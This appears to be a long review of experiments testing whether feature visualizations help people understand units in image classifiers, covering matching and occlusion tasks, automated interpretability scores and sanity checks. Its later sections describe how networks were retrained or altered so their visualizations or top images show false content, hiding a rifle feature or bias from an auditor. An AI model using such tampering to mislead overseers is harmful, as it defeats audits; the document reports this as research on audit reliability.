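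Natural exemplars were more helpful for all seven networks. Synthetic images helped more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard ResNet-50 or any other network except InceptionV1. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks yield clearer images, and it suggests that the clearer images are also more informative. Natural exemplars were still far more helpful for this network.

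With natural exemplars, participants scored around 80 per cent for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Participants scored somewhat lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on InceptionV1. With synthetic images, scores tended to be lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. Neither more weights nor more training images made units easier to understand.

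When people used synthetic images, their confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Their confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for at most two networks, whereas with photographs this was true for almost all the networks.

### What happens with less extreme photographs

The queries so far came from the extreme ends of the activation range. In the 2023 study, the strongly activating query was among the top 200 of more than 1.2 million training photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme queries for the standard ResNet-50 and for a version trained on captioned images. They kept the same extreme references but took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating query from correspondingly less extreme photographs at the low end.

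A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than almost all the others, but in a collection of this size, more than 12,000 photographs still activate it more strongly. With such queries, accuracy with synthetic references fell close to chance. Accuracy with natural exemplars also dropped sharply, and it fell further at each of the two harder levels, where Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic images. How well people understood a unit in the easy version was a poor predictor of how much their accuracy would fall in the harder ones.

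This result limits what anyone can conclude from the high scores in the easy version. People who can pick out a unit's most extreme photographs may know very little about how it responds to the rest, including those that activate it quite strongly. This limit applies to both natural exemplars and synthetic images. The evidence for synthetic images comes from one difficulty level and two networks with the same architecture. Neither network is InceptionV1, on which researchers developed the method, so it is unclear how far accuracy would fall for that network.

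Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit's most extreme activations formed a separate group, they might reflect a different kind of response from activations at the 95th percentile, and references from one group could not be expected to explain queries from the other. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 InceptionV1 units, and each distribution had a single peak with a smoothly declining tail. They concluded that the easy and hard queries probably reflect the same kind of behaviour.

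The plots make a sharp break unlikely, but they don't show that the unit responds to the same thing throughout. Suppose a unit responds strongly to fur and half as strongly to grass. Photographs contain fur and grass in all amounts, so the activations could form one smooth curve, with fur at the top and a mixture further down. References from the top would then show only fur. The test would then be fair in a different sense, because it would have found something that references from the extremes leave out.

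### Correct answers by elimination

Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said the weakly activating references were crucial. If one query clearly belonged with those references, they chose the other. A person can do this without any idea of what activates the unit.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy contributes. They took trials for two networks from the 2023 study, kept the weakly activating references, and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the task measured only an understanding of what activates the unit, people should have scored 50 per cent. Their scores were significantly higher for both networks, at 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32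 (1,840 trials).

The baseline therefore differs between networks, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. In the 2023 study, people scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, the order reversed, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But the reversal depends on the method of correction. The largest possible gain over the baseline was 40 points for ResNet-50 and about 46 for ViT-B/32, and people achieved a little under 60 per cent of it for both, which makes the two networks about equal. The control experiment shows that small differences between networks are not reliable, but it doesn't establish a new ranking.

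Elimination also affects the comparison between synthetic and natural references. In the natural condition the weak references are photographs too, so people can more easily see that a query belongs with them. That may explain why weak references helped more there. It can't explain the whole advantage of photographs over synthetic images, because people also did better with photographs when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strong reference and no weak ones.

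### Replacing the human raters

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published the answers they had collected as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), so that others could develop an automatic substitute. A year later, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced one, the Machine Interpretability Score.

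The score comes from a program that performs the same forced-choice task by comparing images. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. DreamSim converts each image into a list of numbers with the help of several vision networks, which its developers had adjusted to match human judgements of similarity, and then compares the lists. Let $f(q,e)$ be the similarity of a query $q$ to a reference $e$. The similarity of a query to a set $E$ of $K$ references is the average:

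$$s(q,E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q,e)$$

Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two queries. The program calculates how much closer each query is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

The predicted probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two queries:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

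The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability rises. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$ to the human answers, using 5 per cent of the units in the dataset. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

For example, suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so that $\Delta(q^+) = 0.30$. Suppose the weak query has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so that $\Delta(q^-) = -0.10$. The difference is 0.40. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 5, the program predicts a correct answer with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$.

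The score matched the human results closely. Its correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Because each unit had only about 30 human answers, its measured accuracy contains random error, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82. To test the score on units that people had not yet judged, they recruited 236 people to judge the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring of these units for InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with the random units from the earlier study in between.

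The program predicts people's results for a unit almost as well as the noise in the data allows, even though DreamSim measures only how alike the images look and has no information about the unit. It is therefore plausible that people also solve the task largely by visual resemblance, as in the example of the feather unit. The correlation doesn't prove this, since a unit that responds to one clear feature would also tend to have references that look alike. Still, a high score, from people or from the program, is weak evidence that anyone has identified the feature.

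The formula also rewards elimination. Rearranging its terms gives

$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = [s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)] + [s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)]$$

If the strong references are uninformative, both queries resemble them equally and the first bracket is zero. The second bracket is still positive if the weak query looks more like the weak references than the strong query does. In the example it is 0.15, so the program would still predict 68 per cent correct answers. The shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in the human task therefore contributes to the score.

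### What the score found at scale

Without human raters, Zimmermann and colleagues could examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They calculated that using human raters would cost over a billion dollars. Their main analysis used natural exemplars as references throughout, so these results are about natural exemplars. They show in an appendix that the score also works for feature visualizations, though it may need different settings.

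Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. This fits its reputation as an unusually interpretable network, and suggests that findings from the many feature visualization studies that used it may not generalize to other networks. More accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation roughly −0.5). The best units scored similarly across networks, and most of the variation came from the worst units. The networks with the widest spread of scores had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above chance.

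Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined while the network's accuracy improved. They suggested that a network first learns simple detectors, for example of colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to interpret. Before training, when the weights were random, the average was already above chance, apparently because many units depended on colour, which people can match. A unit can therefore score above chance even though the network has not learned anything.

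### Newer measures

Later researchers proposed measures that don't rely on a forced choice. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's example images into numerical representations of their content and uses these to calculate four quantities: how clear the common theme is, whether there are several distinct themes, how similar two concepts are, and how redundant a set of concepts is. User studies compared the first three with human judgements. Measuring whether there are several themes could help with polysemantic units, because a low forced-choice score doesn't show whether a unit responds to several clear things or to nothing recognizable.

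Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks. In one, people see a new photograph and click where they expect a feature to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. People can't answer by elimination because there is no second photograph to rule out. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single units, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The analysis included about 13,400 answers from 377 people on six vision transformers.

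On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer trained on labelled photographs had a median score of 86. Four general-purpose networks of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of these four, although it had the lowest score. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with synthetic images in the 2023 study.

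Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between these scores and accuracy on ImageNet, and concluded that a network's capability does little to predict its interpretability. Their result is compatible with the pattern in the 835 networks. The correlation for the clicking task was −0.48, close to the earlier figure, but six networks are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from chance.

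Three of the four researchers had also helped to develop MACO, the newer visualization method. Every explanation they showed included a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. The 2017 article recommended this kind of combination. Because participants always saw all three together, it's impossible to tell from the scores whether the synthetic image added anything to the photographs.

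## Do the images show what causes a unit to respond?

People can match photographs without knowing which feature causes a unit to respond, so the matching experiments could not show whether synthetic images isolate that cause. Testing this requires asking people to predict how the activation will change when a photograph is altered. For example, covering a bird's wing should lower a feather detector's activation much more than covering its beak, but a person who thinks the unit detects beaks would expect the opposite.

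Zimmermann and colleagues based their 2021 experiment on the idea that understanding a causal relation includes knowing how a change in one variable affects another. If a feature visualization shows people what causes a unit's response, they should be able to predict how an intervention would affect that response.

Activation maximization is a very broad intervention because it replaces the whole input with a synthetic image $\tilde{x}$. *What is Missing?* (2026) writes this in the notation of causal models as $do(x := \tilde{x})$. A counterfactual explanation instead looks for a minimal change to an existing input that leads to a different output. Replacing everything at once doesn't measure how much each part of an ordinary photograph contributes, so the viewer has to infer that from the synthetic image.

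### The occlusion task

Each trial starts with a photograph that activates one unit of InceptionV1 very strongly. A program covers part of the photograph with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and tries every position. If $x_p$ is the photograph with the patch at position $p$, the program selects

$$p^+ = \arg\max_p f(x_p), \qquad p^- = \arg\min_p f(x_p)$$

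The patch at $p^-$ lowers the activation as far as a patch of this size can, while the patch at $p^+$ leaves it as high as possible. Participants see both covered copies and choose the one that activates the unit more strongly. Guessing is correct half the time. Participants see no weakly activating references, so they can't use the elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues found in the matching task.

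The experiment covered 18 units, two from each of the nine inception modules, with ten photographs per unit. Participants in one condition saw nine synthetic images made with the 2017 method, and those in another saw nine natural exemplars. Those in a mixed condition saw five natural exemplars and four synthetic images. Those in a blurred condition saw the natural exemplars blurred except for one square, placed to keep the activation as high as possible. A control group saw no reference images.

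Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk completed each condition, and none took part in more than one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced workers who failed any of their checks. Workers had to answer at least two of three obvious control trials correctly, choose each side at least once, and spend a plausible amount of time on the instructions and the whole experiment. Those who saw references also had to complete a block of four practice trials without an error within five attempts. Zimmermann and Borowski themselves were the two experts and answered every trial in all five conditions.

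A covered photograph might be so unusual that the network processes it abnormally. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's five most likely categories before and after covering, which overlapped for 97.8 per cent of the images. This is some evidence that the network as a whole processes covered images normally, but it doesn't directly test the unit.

### People did equally well with every kind of reference

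The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors.

| References shown | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
| Natural | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Blurred except for one square | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |

The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4 per cent for crowd workers with synthetic images, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Crowd workers did significantly better with any kind of reference than with none, and synthetic images had no significant advantage over the alternatives. The mixed condition was also an initial test of whether synthetic images and photographs work better together. They did not in this task, although the synthetic images replaced some of the photographs instead of adding to them.

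Carelessness is unlikely to explain why the workers' scores were so similar. The experts scored only slightly higher, and workers took about seven seconds per trial with synthetic images, compared with four when they had no references. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the matching task with 260 crowd workers, who scored 84 per cent with photographs and 65 per cent with synthetic images. So the large advantage of photographs in matching disappeared when people had to predict the effect of a patch. This fits the suspicion that photographs help in the matching task partly because they look like the images being matched.

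People can also do fairly well on the occlusion task by following simple rules that use no information about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four of them:

| Rule for choosing a copy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Keep the more varied region visible | 63% |
| Keep the region people are likely to look at visible | 61% |
| Keep the centre visible | 49% |

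For the first rule, three of the researchers judged which patch hid more of the main object. They were too unsure to choose in 58 of the 180 trials, so they used random answers for those. When they took the majority vote instead of averaging their three scores, the rule reached 70 per cent, more than crowd workers achieved with any references. A score of 67 per cent is therefore weak evidence that someone has understood a particular unit.

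Participants also agreed with one another less when they saw synthetic images than when they saw photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.14 for synthetic images and 0.33 for photographs. Two people who are each right 67 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would give the same answer in $0.67^2 + 0.33^2 \approx 56$ per cent of trials, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.12. The value for synthetic images was barely higher. The same synthetic images apparently gave different people different ideas about the unit, perhaps because, as Zimmermann and colleagues suggest, people are less familiar with such images.

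Scores also varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. One unit in a late layer, which seems to respond to a combination of yellow and black, was easy under all conditions. For many others, people scored only slightly above chance, and for one early unit they scored clearly below it. Scores usually depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference.

### How much the result rules out

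The experiment contradicts the idea that synthetic images help people understand causes much better than photographs do, at least for these units and patches. It can't exclude a small advantage, because the margins of 4 and 3 points for the synthetic and natural conditions give their difference a margin of about 5 points ($\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2}$). It also doesn't show that synthetic images carry no causal information, since people did better with them than without references.

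In the blurred condition, each reference image came close to showing the cause, because it had one clear square that kept the unit's activation high. People still scored no better with these images, so the task itself may be hard, which is a further reason to doubt the comparison. Some units may not respond to anything a person can name, and the feature may be hard to find in some query photographs. If most units are hard for such reasons, even excellent explanations would produce scores in the sixties.

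A more specific problem is the size of the patch. Its side is 40 per cent of the photograph's, so it covers about 16 per cent of the area. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely they could cover the responsible part. They had used the example of a dog's eye to explain the causal claim, but in many photographs a patch this large would hide the eye and most of the face together. A person who thinks the unit detects faces would then choose the same copy as a person who correctly thinks it detects eyes, so the task could not measure the precision that synthetic images supposedly offer.

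On some trials, the two patches also had similar effects. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the relative difference

$$d = \frac{f(x_{p^+}) - f(x_{p^-})}{f(x)}$$

If a photograph gives an activation of 10 and the covered copies give 9 and 4, for example, $d$ is 0.5. If the copies give 7 and 6, $d$ is only 0.1, and even someone who knows what the unit detects may struggle to choose. This could easily happen when a texture such as fur fills the whole picture. $d$ varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was larger. For units in the pooling branches of the inception modules, the rank correlation between $d$ and accuracy was 0.49. It was 0.43 even for people without references, so people did better on larger differences partly because these were easier to guess from the photograph alone.

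A better test would use patches of several sizes, including some that cover only one of two features that usually occur together. It would use trials with a clear difference in activation, but ones where people couldn't guess the correct answer just from which image keeps the main object visible. It would also include more networks and keep both the natural exemplars and the condition without references. Later experiments made some of these changes.

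### Repeating the task with other networks

Fel and colleagues adapted the occlusion task in 2023 to evaluate MACO. They tested output units for 19 categories, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In a pilot study with the original patch positions, people without references were right 83 per cent of the time. The less harmful patch often lay on the background, which made the choice trivial, so they moved that patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

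The main experiment included answers from 174 people. Each person saw reference images made with the 2017 method, reference images made with one of two versions of MACO, or no reference images. People did significantly better with either version of MACO than with the 2017 images or no images. They did not do significantly better with the 2017 images than with none, and Fel and colleagues concluded that the 2017 method does not help people understand deeper networks.

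The figures from the 2023 experiment suggest a more cautious reading. They are differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The two versions of MACO were 0.69 and 0.92 above the control condition, and 0.43 and 0.66 above the 2017 method. The 2017 method was therefore 0.26 above the control, a difference that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3. In the 2021 experiment, the rise from 60 to 67 per cent multiplied the odds by about 1.35. The statistical models differ, so the comparison is rough, but both experiments are compatible with the same small benefit. The 2023 experiment was not precise enough to distinguish that benefit from zero after correcting for multiple comparisons.

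MACO's larger benefit was measured on output units, which stand for named categories, so an image that lets people recognize broccoli may help them as much as the word "broccoli" would. We learn little from this about units in the middle layers, whose features often have no name. The experiment also had no natural exemplars, so we can't tell from it whether MACO helps more than photographs do.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used the occlusion task to test their own visualization method on middle-layer units as well as output units. Forty-two people judged four output units and nine inner units of ResNet50. For the inner units, they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 method. If each person judged every inner unit once, with the methods divided equally, that is 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. VITAL's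 advantage over the 2017 method would then be ten more correct answers across nine units. Görgün and colleagues report no condition with natural exemplars or without references. Given the 83 per cent in Fel and colleagues' pilot, people might have answered many of these trials correctly from the covered photographs alone.

*Sparks of Explainability* restates the MACO experiment and cautions that its basic design, testing one neuron at a time, may not be advisable. A polysemantic unit, for example, responds to several different things, and an image that correctly shows one of them may not help explain the unit's response to a photograph that contains another.

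### Changing one property instead of covering a square

A patch removes shape, colour and texture together, but a realistic edit can be more selective. *DiG-IN* (2023) uses an image generator to alter a photograph so that one neuron's activation rises or falls while the main object stays nearly the same. In photographs of prairie chickens, raising one neuron's activation added dry grass and lowering it removed the grass. The classifier's confidence that the picture showed a prairie chicken changed dramatically, even though the bird looked almost the same. Such an edit separates the bird from its surroundings much better than a square patch does. But the generator influences which realistic changes are available, so an edit may alter several properties together even if the neuron depends on only one.

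Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether seeing the effect of an intervention makes an explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature more useful. Natural exemplars can't separate properties that occur in the same place, such as the colour and texture of a bird's plumage. To address this, their method weakens or strengthens one feature in the network's internal representation of a photograph, then uses a trained decoder to turn the altered representation back into an image. Comparing the resulting images shows what changes with the feature.

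The test reversed the roles of the 2021 experiment. The intervention was now part of the explanation, and the judge had to predict which of two new photographs activates the feature more. Gu and colleagues picked pairs that the network represents very similarly but that differ strongly in the feature's activation, which makes overall resemblance less useful for choosing between them. The judge was a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, so the results don't directly show what people would learn.

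Adding the altered images to strongly activating photographs improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. In the eighth, on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent. Adding weakly activating photographs instead improved accuracy in all eight, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. When the judge already had both kinds of photograph, adding the altered images improved accuracy by at most 1.8 points and reduced it slightly in one case. Seeing an intervention therefore gave the judge some information that the photographs lacked, but weakly activating photographs were more useful for this prediction.

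## Can a unit's image differ from what the unit does with photographs?

When people learn little from a feature visualization, they may have misread it, or the image itself may be misleading. To separate these explanations, Geirhos and colleagues studied the networks without human viewers. They first altered networks so that a unit's image was unrelated to the unit's response to photographs, then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered network.

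### Networks that show a false image

Geirhos and colleagues define feature visualization as unreliable if a unit's image changes while its behaviour on relevant test data stays the same. The definition is limited to relevant data because a unit that responded exactly as before to every possible input would also produce the same image. For an image classifier, the relevant inputs are photographs, so an alteration has to change the unit's response to the images that occur during the search without changing its response to photographs.

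A unit's image can differ from what the unit does with photographs because synthetic images are easy to tell from photographs, so a network can treat the two differently. The search starts from noise, and the image doesn't look like a photograph at any step. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small program to distinguish the two kinds of image, and it was right 99.49 per cent of the time on images it had not seen before. Synthetic images also tend to activate units far more strongly than photographs do, by a factor of about ten in InceptionV1, according to Borowski and colleagues. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, an optimized image raised the predicted response of a face-selective region about four times as much as a portrait photograph did.

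In one altered version of InceptionV1, every output unit responded to photographs almost exactly as before, but its feature visualization showed the image of another unit, 100 places away in the list of categories. In another version, the search produced somewhat distorted copies of pictures the researchers had chosen, including the Mona Lisa. They also altered one layer of a ResNet-50, and then of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so that all 512 units in that layer had nearly the same image. The table shows the effect on top-1 accuracy, the share of ImageNet validation photographs for which the correct category gets the highest score.

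| Altered network | What the feature visualizations showed | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, output units | the Mona Lisa or another unit's image | fell from 69.146% to 68.744% |
| ResNet-50, 512 units of one layer | nearly the same image for every unit | did not change |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, same layer | nearly the same image for every unit | fell from 63.924% to 63.784% |

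The drop for InceptionV1 amounts to about 200 of the 50,000 photographs. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks produce clearer images, but judging by the result for the adversarially trained network, clearer images do not protect against tampering.

Two networks can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so Geirhos and colleagues compared the predictions of the altered and original networks on two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, while NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of them. The altered ResNet-50's predictions matched the original's for every photograph in both collections. The altered InceptionV1's predictions matched the original's for 99.52 per cent of ImageNet-V2 and 98.62 per cent of NINCO.

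The false images are correct in the narrow sense that the altered unit does respond strongly to them, which is all the search requires. The mistake is to treat them as a guide to how the unit responds to photographs. The demonstrations prove that the method doesn't guarantee such a connection, but they don't show how often it fails in ordinary networks.

Other researchers got similar results by retraining alone. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues changed units' synthetic images (*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, 2024), and Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues changed which natural images most activated the units (*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, 2023).

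### What an outside auditor can rely on

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggested including feature visualization in tests of AI applications. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to hide something about its network from a regulator who uses the method. They conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable auditing tool for a third party.

Bareeva and colleagues demonstrated such a case with a weapon classifier for photographs that they had trained to count assault rifles as harmless. An auditor could split the network's activations into features, look at a synthetic image for each, and trace the classifier's decisions back to them. Before any tampering, this would reveal that a feature for assault rifles contributes to the answer "no weapon". After they tampered with the network, the image for the same feature resembled a penguin, so the auditor would see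 only that penguins count as harmless. The classifier still classed every assault rifle as harmless, and it recognized 98.04 per cent of other weapons, compared with 99.30 per cent before.

The feature's natural exemplars revealed the tampering. Bareeva and colleagues compared the 100 test photographs that activated the feature most before and after the change. The overlap between the two lists was 0.84 (the number of photographs in both divided by the number in either), so about 91 of the 100 were the same. None showed a penguin. An auditor would not have the earlier list, but would notice that a feature whose image shows a penguin responds most strongly to photographs of rifles. This works only if the auditor's collection includes suitable photographs, because without any rifles in it there might be no obvious contradiction.

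The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are not a reliable reference either. Nanfack and colleagues altered AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, so that goldfish photographs were among the strongest activators of many units in one layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The synthetic images hardly changed, and one unit still appeared from its image to detect cats, although most of its strongest activators were now photographs of goldfish.

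In another experiment, Nanfack and colleagues made a biased network look fairer. They changed 200 units that respond to people so that the photographs that activated many of them most strongly showed a more even mix of men and women. The network's decisions remained almost as biased as before. For example, the gap between the sexes in how often it recognized baseball players fell from about 77 percentage points to 73. A regulator who judged the units by their photographs would have thought the network fairer than it was.

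An auditor should therefore look at both kinds of image, because contradictions between them were a warning sign in the penguin and goldfish cases. But agreement between them doesn't prove that they accurately show what the unit does. Geirhos and colleagues caution that even using both may be unreliable, though neither of the two retraining studies tried to falsify both kinds of image for the same unit.

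Geirhos and colleagues grant that such deception may rarely be plausible, and that they don't know whether it will become realistic. Most developers don't want to deceive anyone. But they argue that a method's reliability should not depend on good intentions. This argument is persuasive for audits, which exist partly because outsiders can't simply trust the developer. It is much less persuasive for researchers who study a network that they or their colleagues trained.

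Some tampering is also easy to detect. An auditor needs access to a network's internals to calculate the gradient, and can usually use that access to inspect the network's design. Bareeva and colleagues point out that this inspection would easily reveal the parts that Geirhos and colleagues added to their networks. Tampering by retraining, however, adds no parts for an inspection to find. Geirhos and colleagues expect that people could easily detect any particular form of tampering once they knew about it, and that someone would then invent another. Adversarial examples followed this pattern, with each new defence prompting a new attack.

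Two simple changes to the search settings did not solve the problem. When Geirhos and colleagues started the search from a photograph instead of noise, the altered ResNet-50 still produced nearly identical images. Switching off the random shifts and rotations made the synthetic images for InceptionV1 look quite different, but they were still just as easy to tell from photographs.

### A check on unaltered networks

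An ordinary network might process synthetic images separately from photographs even though nobody designed it to, because different activations in the earlier layers can lead to the same high score at the end. Geirhos and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing feature visualizations with photographs layer by layer, which they call a sanity check.

They used the output units of InceptionV1, because researchers know what each unit should respond to. They picked ten categories at random and made ten images for each with the 2017 method. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, excluding those the network misclassified.

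The check compares two images at a time. The researchers run both through the network and, for each layer, calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of activations. This measure ranks the activations in each set by size and compares the rankings, giving 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so multiplying every activation in one set by ten would not change the result. For the same reason, the generally higher activations of synthetic images don't lower it by themselves.

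Geirhos and colleagues counted 138 layers and sub-layers in InceptionV1, the largest of which produces 802,816 activations per image. They estimated that comparing photographs across all 1,000 categories would take about 1,800 years, so they used ten categories and a sample of the possible pairs.

For each layer, they averaged three kinds of comparison. Let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the average similarity between photographs of the same category, $s_{\text{different}}$ the average between photographs of different categories, and $s_{\text{viz}}$ the average between a category's feature visualizations and its photographs. The normalized similarity is

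$$\frac{s_{\text{viz}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the visualizations resemble the category's photographs as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A value of 0 means that the visualizations resemble the category's photographs no more than photographs of unrelated things do. For example, if $s_{\text{viz}}$ is 0.32, $s_{\text{different}}$ is 0.30 and $s_{\text{same}}$ is 0.50 in some layer, the value is $(0.32 - 0.30)/(0.50 - 0.30) = 0.1$, so the visualizations' similarity to the photographs is only a tenth of the way from the level for unrelated photographs to the level for photographs of the same category.

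The actual results stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the check to a newer method that starts from a photograph, and it also reports low correlations in most layers for conventional feature visualizations.

Normalized values are sensitive to small changes where the denominator is small. If $s_{\text{same}}$ were 0.32 and $s_{\text{different}}$ 0.30, a change of 0.01 in $s_{\text{viz}}$ would move the result by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers. The long stretch of values near 0 is therefore better evidence than the value for any single layer.

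### Are the images just unfamiliar?

A reviewer asked whether feature visualizations fail the check simply because they are unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2 and then from NINCO. They argued that if unfamiliarity were enough to explain the low similarity, unfamiliar photographs of the same category should also have low similarity to one another. Except in the last few layers, however, these photographs remained much more similar to one another than feature visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. The researchers concluded that unfamiliarity either plays no role or is far greater for feature visualizations than for NINCO photographs.

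The new baselines compare unfamiliar photographs with other photographs from the same collection. They don't show whether an unfamiliar picture of a category produces the same activations as a familiar one, and the check tests whether a feature visualization does this. A closer baseline would compare, for instance, ImageNet photographs of cats with drawings of cats. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the early and middle layers, even though the network still recognized them as cats, a visualization's low score would be weaker evidence against feature visualization. It would be stronger evidence if the drawings scored well.

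### What low similarity can and can't show

Geirhos and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images." Their experiment covered only one network, one visualization method and the output units for ten categories, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. Most research with these images concerns channels in the middle layers. The check did not test those channels, because nobody knows in advance which photographs are the right comparison for them. A channel's natural exemplars could be used instead, but the comparison would then cover only the layers before the channel.

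A more basic objection is that a visualization of a cat unit is meant to leave out whatever doesn't raise the cat score. A photograph of a cat may also contain a sofa, a wall and a shadow, all of which produce activations. The visualization may therefore differ from the photograph in early layers, which respond to edges and textures everywhere in the picture, without misrepresenting how the network recognizes cats.

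Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges and colours. But Olah and colleagues had described the middle and high layers as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts. Photographs of cats share such parts, so if the network has units for paws, a good visualization of a cat should activate them too. The similarity stayed low well into the middle layers, which differences in edges and colours can't fully explain.

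This answers the objection about early layers well, but the check's similarity measure also causes problems in the middle layers. The correlation includes every activation in a layer, whether or not it affects the cat score. Two photographs of cats may correlate partly because both show a room, and a visualization without a room lacks that similarity. If the check gave more weight to activations that influence the cat unit, it would come closer to comparing how the network computes the cat score.

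The correlation also compares activations position by position, so it counts the same detector responding on the left of one image and on the right of another as a difference. Photographs of one category often share a layout, because photographers tend to put the main object near the middle, while feature visualizations often scatter pieces of an object across the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the mismatch is due to layout.

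The zero point of the scale is also a problem, because a result of 0 need not mean that the visualization and the photographs share no features of the category. Even photographs of unrelated things resemble each other in general ways, such as having smooth areas and ordinary lighting, and this resemblance is part of $s_{\text{different}}$. Real correlations don't add up neatly, but suppose that this general resemblance contributes 0.30 and a shared category adds 0.20, so that $s_{\text{different}}$ is 0.30 and $s_{\text{same}}$ is 0.50. A visualization of a cat might have only half of the general resemblance, 0.15, but gain another 0.15 because it shows features of a cat. Its similarity to photographs of cats would then be 0.30, and the normalized result would be 0, although it has three quarters of what the category contributes.

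The published check lacks a fourth comparison that would help, between a category's visualizations and photographs of other categories. In the example, that similarity would be 0.15, half the value for photographs of cats, which would reveal the shared features. If the two values were equal in a real network, the case against the images would be much stronger.

The rise in similarity in the last third of the layers is also hard to interpret. The search changes the image to raise the cat unit's score, which the network calculates from the layer just before it. We should therefore expect some similarity to photographs of cats near the end, even if the activations in earlier layers are quite different. Geirhos and colleagues likewise warn that higher similarity in late layers doesn't show that the network processed the image and the photographs in the same way to get there.

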